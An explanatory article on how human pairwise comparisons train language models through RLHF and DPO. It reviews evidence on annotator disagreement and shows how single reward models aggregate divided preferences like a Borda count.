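# Modelling Human Preferences as Distributions Instead of Single Binary Choices in Language Model Alignment

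## How people's comparisons train a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. In the first and largest stage of training, it learns only to predict what comes next in a huge body of writing, so afterwards it may well continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, relying on people's judgement for much of this stage. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers because they often find this much easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity seldom have one correct version to imitate.

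People often disagree about which response is better. The usual method fits a single scoring function to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one person with slightly unsteady judgement. The alternative is to estimate a distribution of preferences across people. Both approaches build on the same mathematics: a model of how people choose, a loss function, and a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point.

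### Turning choices into scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. One network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first would score highly. OpenAI later applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

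From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, which is a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number. That number is the reward, r(a), for an answer a to a given prompt. Nobody ever observes a reward directly, so fitting one takes an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's version of 1952:

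P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward wins with probability 0.73. A gap of 2 raises this to 0.88, and a gap of 3 to 0.95. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 5 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

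Developers then adjust the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l))

Suppose 100 people judge the same pair of answers and 73 of them choose a. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the average loss is 0.69. At a gap of 1 in favour of a, the loss falls to 0.58. At a gap of 2 it rises to 0.67, because the model now gives too low a probability to b, which 27 people chose. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a equals the vote share p, the fraction of people who chose a. This happens at a gap of log(p/(1 − p)).

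### Turning scores into a policy

Seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, the language model is a policy, π. RLHF changes the policy so that its answers earn higher rewards. The reward model is only an estimate, however, and unrestrained optimisation finds answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model, π₀, and maximise

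average reward of the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the weight β sets the price. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy in the formula. Only the divergence depends on the policy being evaluated, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does better than the one in the formula.

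Computing Z means summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. RLHF gets near the optimum by trial instead: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, DPO, by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

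r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

which contains nothing but the policy, the starting model and the recorded choices. Developers can minimise it directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The policy now doubles as a reward model: its reward for an answer, up to a constant, is β times the log of how much likelier the answer has become. DPO therefore keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and everything that follows from it.

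Both routes remain in use. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages that follow initial text prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still includes reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, which its developers chose over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. No person voted on 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs. The developers took the winning answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the losing answer from one with 0.6 billion, so these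 pairs have a recorded winner but no vote share.

### Three assumptions that often go under one name

The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability for every pair and allows for people sometimes choosing the option with the lower reward, so it is neither binary nor deterministic. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits predicted agreement to 95% however large the reward gap. When people call the whole method "binary" and "deterministic", the words refer to three assumptions, about the labels, the reward function and the policy. A developer can drop any of these while keeping the others.

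A hard label records which answer won, but not how strong the preference was or how divided people were. Developers store it as 1 or 0 and usually discard ties. Most large pipelines rely mainly on hard labels, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). A hundred separate hard labels on one pair, 73 one way and 27 the other, still contain the vote share, and minimising the loss recovers it. That information is lost if the pair has only one label, in which case the network can learn about the split only by pooling similar pairs. It is also lost if someone replaces the hundred labels with the majority verdict. Every label then favours the same answer, so widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the loss, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. The loss function also accepts fractional labels. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues were already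 storing each judgement as a pair of weights, with all the weight on the chosen clip or half on each for a tie, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have worked just as well.

Fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons treats people as if they had the same preferences, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the preference homogeneity assumption. The paper points out that the psychological theory behind the Bradley-Terry model described how an individual chooses, and it proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of people who each follow one. For example, suppose half the people value answer a 3 points above b and see no difference between b and c, while the other half see no difference between a and b and value both 3 points above c. Overall, a beats b and b beats c with probability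 0.73 each, and a beats c with probability 0.95. A single reward function that matches both 0.73s needs a gap of just under 1 point for each pair, which puts a just under 2 points above c and predicts 0.88 instead of 0.95. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted function is a compromise that ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives on average (their Borda count).

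Some models let people differ only in how reliably they pick the answer they value more. They multiply the reward gap by a choice sharpness, κ, which measures this reliability, so the win probability becomes sigmoid(κ(r(a) − r(b))). With a gap of 1, someone with κ = 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and someone with κ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues count this as a common way to model differences between annotators, although everyone in such a model values the answers the same way.

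The optimisation step pushes the policy towards the top-scoring answer, and β controls how far. Suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often and a has a reward 1 point higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives a 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.5 it gives a 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99%, so a 73-to-27 split among people becomes near-certainty in the model. With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls preference collapse.

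Sharpening is sometimes appropriate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes: a good model should know about it but not repeat it in half of its answers. Whether a policy should mirror a split depends on what people disagree about, so the vote share alone isn't enough to decide.

The three assumptions are separate, so fixing one does not fix the others. A developer can train on exact vote shares and still fit one reward function for everyone, or fit several reward functions using only hard labels. A developer can also keep hard labels and a single reward function, but set β high enough that the policy's answers stay varied.

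### Two ways to arrive at 70%

Suppose the vote share for a over b is p = 0.7. Each person might have a 70% chance of choosing a, or 70% of people might always choose a while the other 30% always choose b.

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula, set out by Fang and colleagues, is to give each answer a fixed score, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and let the answer with the higher total win. The formula is the same whether the noise is new each time a person chooses or stays fixed for each person and differs between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call both cases hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as a passing lapse of judgement or the identity of the person choosing. An answer's vote share averages over all of this hidden context.

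If everyone wavers, a model that always gives answer a serves everyone's mild preference, but if people are divided, it gives 30% of them an answer they would reject every time. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) propose averaging out the noise in the first case and personalising the model in the second. They also describe a third case, in which 40% of people firmly prefer a and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random. The vote share is again 0.7, but the sensible response may be to ask for more information. They prove that these cases cannot be distinguished using anonymous data, meaning comparisons with no record of which ones came from the same person.

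Standard training does not try to distinguish the wavering population from the divided one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the vote share and the model's predicted probability. A pair therefore affects the result only through its vote share and how often it appears in the data. For a single pair, both populations lead to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and to the same policy afterwards. DPO does not distinguish them either, because it uses the same loss with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy.

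Distributional methods retain information about how people disagree. The smallest change is to keep the single reward function but train it on the vote share for each pair, so that if 70% of people prefer one answer, the target is 0.7 instead of 1. This target is called a soft label. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a distribution of scores, which can distinguish an answer that some people love and others hate from one that everyone finds passable. Mixture models fit several reward functions to the same data and weight each by the share of choices it accounts for. Personalised models go furthest and give each person their own reward function. These functions usually share many parameters because each person makes only a limited number of comparisons.

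## How much people disagree, and how much of it is noise

Information about how people disagree is worth keeping only if they disagree often and would do so again on another day. Measuring how often annotators (the people who make the comparisons) disagree is easy if several of them judge the same pair. Finding out whether the disagreement would last is much harder, because it requires asking the same people again.

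### How often annotators agree

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculated the fraction of annotators who sided with the majority on each pair in three datasets of human votes, then averaged it over all pairs. This average majority share was 63% in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers to general requests, and 74% in HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair. It was 84% in Reddit TL;DR, where an average of 7.56 people compared each pair of summaries of Reddit posts.

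These shares limit how accurately a model can predict individual votes if it makes the same prediction for everyone. If three out of four people choose answer a, the best single prediction matches three of the four votes. The model's highest possible accuracy against individual votes is therefore the majority share averaged over all pairs, though the same model could score 100% against the majority verdicts. A reward model that matches 70% of individual votes may thus be close to the limit on one dataset and well below it on another.

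With so few people per pair, however, some majorities appear by chance. Four fair coin flips have an average majority share of 69%, and three have 75%. A model has to predict before anyone votes, so it can't anticipate these chance majorities, and its maximum accuracy is lower than the majority share. MultiPref's 63% is below even the four-flip figure, probably because Halpern and colleagues included ties in the total without counting them for either answer. Their appendix lists 25% as a possible share in MultiPref, which could not happen if all four annotators had picked a side. The 84% for Reddit TL;DR is better evidence of real agreement, since seven coin flips would average only 66%.

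Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Annotators in both datasets therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but were far from always agreeing.

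### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues analysed the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose developers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref's annotators could call a pair of answers a tie or mark a slight or significant preference for one of them. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

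The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair more than one cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt, read in different ways | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
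| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Another prompt, which asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, was ambiguous. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Errors played a part in only a minority of cases. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements,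 and they conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste.

This is good evidence of how the answers differed but weaker evidence of why people voted as they did, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. The taxonomy also covers only pairs on which people disagreed, and answers can differ in length even when everyone agrees. A vote for the longer answer is recorded the same way whether the annotator chose it on a whim or always wants more detail.

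Standard reward models are about as confident when annotators disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the majority preferences and measured the win probability the models predicted for the answer they scored higher. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the average was 0.79 when no annotator opposed the majority, 0.80 when annotators diverged, and 0.82 when they had significant preferences in both directions. On HelpSteer2, the average was only slightly lower for diverging pairs, at 0.72 against 0.75.

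Training on every individual vote made the MultiPref model less confident on both kinds of pair but no better at distinguishing them, with averages of 0.67 and 0.66. Using small reward gaps to identify diverging pairs did slightly worse than chance on both datasets. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when predictions match the vote shares, but the test pairs were new to the model, so it had to predict from the text alone how divided people would be. A single gap also has to represent both a divided vote and a pair of equally good answers.

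Developers often use language models as judges in place of people, giving them two answers and asking which is better. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with these judges. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74% of pairs) as when agreement was high (73%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner on 57% of diverging pairs and 65% of high-agreement pairs. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

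WildBench uses a language model to judge answers to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 WildBench prompts that their own model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. A developer who deliberately trains a model to refuse whenever people disagree about safety would therefore lose points. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks or analysing them separately.

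### How much depends on who answers

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mostly contain everyday requests. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead sought out subjects on which people were likely to differ. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts, including some about their values and some about controversial subjects. They rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

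In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important. They were far more divided about whether a model should share their values, with an average rating of 54 on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 26. Model rankings also differed by region, with one model ranking four places lower among US participants than overall and another seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

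No single model would therefore have been most people's first choice, but their tastes may not have differed by this much. Each participant had their own conversation, so no two people rated the same answer. A model may have won with one person and lost with another because it handled one prompt better. PRISM is useful for linking people's choices to their backgrounds and stated values, but it can't provide a vote share for any pair of answers.

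In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair, which allows a more direct comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Their votes still ranked the six language models that wrote the answers in the same order, because reversals on individual pairs largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of comparisons.

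Jha warns that this is only slightly reassuring. Two models next to each other in the ranking were only 0.8 percentage points apart, and had a 38% chance of swapping places when the annotators changed. With ten models instead of six, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 86%. Reward models also learn from individual pairs, where the reversals don't cancel out. Jha did not train any reward models, but tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

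Expertise explains only part of the disagreement. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on half of the pairs, so hiring experts would not produce one agreed answer. The two groups also disagreed about as often when one model was much better overall as when the two models were closely matched.

### Votes without a preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't, drawing on sixty years of research into how people answer surveys. They distinguish genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and under different wordings, from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings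 to mind, so these may change with the context. Measurement artefacts come from the task itself, for instance when someone misunderstands it.

Their evidence comes from PRISM, where they found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of these, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

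Rewording had similar effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

These results show that some votes are unreliable, but not that most are. The 57% figure for non-attitudes comes from 44 cases that the researchers selected because they were inconsistent. In PRISM, four in five of the near-identical cases were rated less than 15 points apart. Both datasets also use ratings, which may change because a person is stricter on one day than another, even if they would still choose the same answer in a comparison.

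Averaging may not cancel out the noise, because inconsistent annotators can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Independent random errors would not produce this difference, although the rating scale might produce part of it, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but such filtering could also remove people who hold a more permissive view and apply it unevenly.

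Forcing people to choose a single answer may itself create disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many answers as they liked. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority acceptance. If people had to choose between two such answers, they might split evenly even though most would be content with either. The vote share would be the same if each half found the other half's choice unacceptable.

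However, the 79% figure is weak evidence about these particular prompts. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The study is useful for its method, because asking whether each answer is acceptable provides information that a forced choice leaves out.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked for signs of uncertainty in how people read. For their PreferRead dataset, they blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair. Agreement was again modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The new choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

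Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests that some split votes come from people who found the choice difficult. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially those they rejected, so they could easily miss a mistake in the last paragraph. But annotators who disagreed read just as much of the text as those who agreed and spent slightly longer on each word, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for disagreement. These are small average differences, and they can't show whether any particular vote was a guess.

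### Which disagreement a distribution should capture

Fitting several reward functions, or one for each person, makes sense only if people differ in lasting ways. Some may always want shorter answers, for example, or think that models refuse too often. If people disagree only because each person's choices waver, a single reward function is enough. Disagreement caused by errors calls for better checking. When a prompt is ambiguous, it may be best to ask the user what they meant, because the same person could mean different things on different days.

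The most direct way to separate lasting differences from wavering is to ask the same person twice. Suppose again that the vote share is 0.7. If everyone wavers, a person who judges the pair twice will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), as often as two different people would agree. If people are firmly divided, each person will always repeat their choice, but two different people will still agree only 58% of the time. Lasting differences therefore appear as a gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other.

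The few retests so far suggest that people often change their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had called it much better, but in only 59% of cases where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to a tie, since participants could also say that the answers were about the same. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when the answers were complex and of high quality. Some of their choices were circular, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

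People's general principles seem steadier than their individual choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how an AI model should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though agreeing with one's own earlier statement is an easier test than writing it again from scratch. But when the same people rated and ranked four models after talking to them, the two methods produced the same favourite only 69% of the time.

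Asking the same people to judge the same items again would show how much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is lasting, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated items. Without such data, the claim that most disagreement reflects taste is plausible but unproven. The evidence is stronger for significant preferences, which people repeat more reliably than slight ones.

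Other tests can catch problems that a retest would miss. Swapping the two answers shows whether someone tends to choose whichever comes first, and rewording the prompt shows whether they are reacting to its phrasing. Neither test would detect a difference in how people understand the question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both may answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. To detect this, researchers need to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to related questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting by repeating a small subset of the items, which is cheaper.

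## What a single reward function learns from people who disagree

Developers usually train on data that mixes lasting disagreement with noise, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. When people disagree, that score can't match everyone's view, and it may not match the average of their views. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to a divided group's preferences are using a voting rule called Borda count, even if they don't mean to.

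### Hidden context

Hidden context is whatever affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues include people's identities, lapses of judgement, circumstances such as the day of the week, and differences in what developers ask people to judge. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both has no input showing which of the two each annotator was judging.

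Let z stand for the hidden context and u(a, z) for how much a person in that context values answer a. If people always choose the answer they value more, and choose at random when they value both equally, the vote share for a over b is

p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z))

Each choice depends only on which option the person values more, so someone who barely prefers option a adds as much to its vote share as someone who badly needs it.

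### Why the scores follow Borda count

Voters in a Borda election rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. An answer's Borda count is its average vote share against the other answers, which is the same score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts.

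Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on voting theory and alignment, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, moving any one answer's score up or down no longer helps. For answer a, this means that

average over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of p(a, b)

The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual win rate, or Borda count. (Both averages treat a comparison of a with itself as a tie.) If we replace r(a) on the left with a number t, the average of sigmoid(t − r(b)) is the same increasing function of t for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

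The model can satisfy this equation even if it predicts the wrong probability for every pair. In the earlier example of two groups who valued three answers differently, a beat b and b beat c with probability 0.73 each, and a beat c with probability 0.95. The best-fitting scores put neighbouring answers 1.18 apart and predict 0.77, 0.77 and 0.91. All three predictions are wrong, but a's average win rate is 0.84 in both the data and the model.

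The survey traces the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper, though he and later statisticians assumed that one set of scores explained all the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to people who disagree. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also orders answers by Borda count, in that an answer with a higher count has a larger ratio of its new probability to its probability under the starting model.

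The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked it in a simulation with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. An answer from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half. The average value therefore rises with the answer's number across the whole range, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

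Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so their rankings may differ from Borda count, sometimes for the worse. The survey describes a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's fixed features, using learned weights. Such a model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit can rank a pair wrongly even when annotators agree on it unanimously. This could not happen if the model could set each answer's score independently.

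### Mild majorities and intense minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information costs 80% of users 1 unit of value each and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average effect is positive:

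0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Yet the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons. If there are only two answers, the reward model scores it log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, below the other. If the starting model gives both equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy mentions the grant in about one in a million answers. The result would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

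An answer may also harm the minority. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value an answer at 1, and the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Everyone values the alternative at 0.5. The offensive answer has the lower average, at −0.1, but wins 56% of comparisons if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference between Borda count and average utility by rewriting Borda count as an average percentile. An answer's percentile for one person is the share of answers that person values less, with ties counted as half, and Borda count averages this over everyone. Average utility averages the values themselves. Once an answer is at the top of someone's list, its percentile can't rise any further, however much they value it. If a person's values follow a bell curve, the percentile changes quickly in the middle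 and slowly at both ends, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in average utility.

Borda count still partly reflects how strong preferences are, because people who strongly prefer one answer to another often rank other answers between the two. Suppose the college chatbot has eleven possible answers. The 80% rank the standard answer first and the grant answer second, while the 20% rank the grant answer first and the standard answer last. People order the other nine in no particular way. The grant answer has a Borda count of 0.92 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) and the standard answer has 0.80. The reward model therefore scores the grant answer higher, even though 80% of people prefer the standard one.

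Inconsistent choices also carry information about how strong people's preferences are. In the two-answer version, suppose that people keep the same values but choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, where the choice sharpness κ sets how reliably they act on those values. At κ = 1, high-income students, who have only a mild preference, pick the grant answer 27% of the time, and its vote share rises from 0.20 to 0.42. At κ = 0.1 the share reaches 0.53, so the reward model favours the grant answer.

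Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility agree if the hidden context meets one condition. The amount by which a person's value for an answer differs from that answer's average must be independent between answers and follow the same distribution for all of them (with one technical restriction that common distributions such as the normal satisfy). Two answers then differ only in their averages, so the one with the higher average is at least as likely to beat any third answer. Passing lapses of judgement might meet this condition. The grant example does not, because only one of its answers divides people. Real answers probably often break the condition too, since a refusal is likely to divide people more than a routine reply.

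A reward model can fail to rank an answer first even when a majority prefers it to every alternative and it has the highest average value. In another example from the same paper, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the other 10%, who all value a at 0. Everyone values c at 2. The average values of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. Answer a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but b beats c with 90%. This gives b a Borda count of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for a, so the reward model ranks b first.

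If a developer replaced the votes with majority verdicts before training, the order would change. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Answer a would come first in this example, but the grant answer would still lose in the two-answer case. Switching between vote shares and majority verdicts therefore changes the voting rule but doesn't make it measure average utility, which no method can do reliably from anonymous comparisons alone.

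Giving less weight to intense preferences can also protect people. Suppose 1% of users would value propaganda for their cause at 1,000, while everyone else would lose 5 from seeing it. Average utility is +5.05, so a policy that maximised it would produce the propaganda. Borda count would give the result the 99% prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. One person's 10 is also hard to compare with another's. The case for counting intensity is strongest when it reflects real stakes, such as whether a student can afford college.

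### Compromise answers

Shirali and colleagues also show how a reward model can favour an answer that few people love. Three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| Summary | Group that loves long summaries | Group that loves short summaries | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
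| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the first and third groups each pick medium over short 73% of the time, and the second group does so 5% of the time. Medium therefore beats short 50.3% of the time overall, and by symmetry it beats long equally often. Short and long tie. The reward model ranks medium first even though it has the lowest average. Shirali and colleagues call this result mediocrity promotion.

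The reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 higher than for the other lengths. If the starting model chooses each length a third of the time and β is 0.1, the trained policy chooses medium 36% of the time. Training on the average reward would have cut this to under 2%. In this example, the reward model barely promotes medium summaries. Its larger failure is that its rewards barely reflect how much two of the groups would gain from the other lengths.

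It is debatable whether medium is the wrong choice. A medium summary gives everyone 1, whereas a long one gives one group 4 and the other two nothing. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that Borda count tends to choose compromises that no group strongly opposes. Critics reply that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Medium is a reasonable choice if one summary has to serve all three groups. A model that can find out what each reader wants can do better, but a single reward function gives a summary the same score whoever reads it.

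### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with, so the ranking can change even if nobody's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups. The first values answers a, b and c at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. Answer b narrowly beats a, with 50.2% of the vote, but a wins 57% against c, while b wins only 52%. If a and b appear equally often in the comparisons, b ranks first when c makes up 2% of the answers, and a ranks first when c makes up 4%. Answer c is neither group's favourite, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not remove its effect on the ranking.

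Language models can easily cause such shifts because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the rewards that standard RLHF learns. In the example above, a few more paraphrases of c could reverse the order of a and b. The number of paraphrases in a dataset may depend more on how developers sampled and filtered the answers than on what people prefer.

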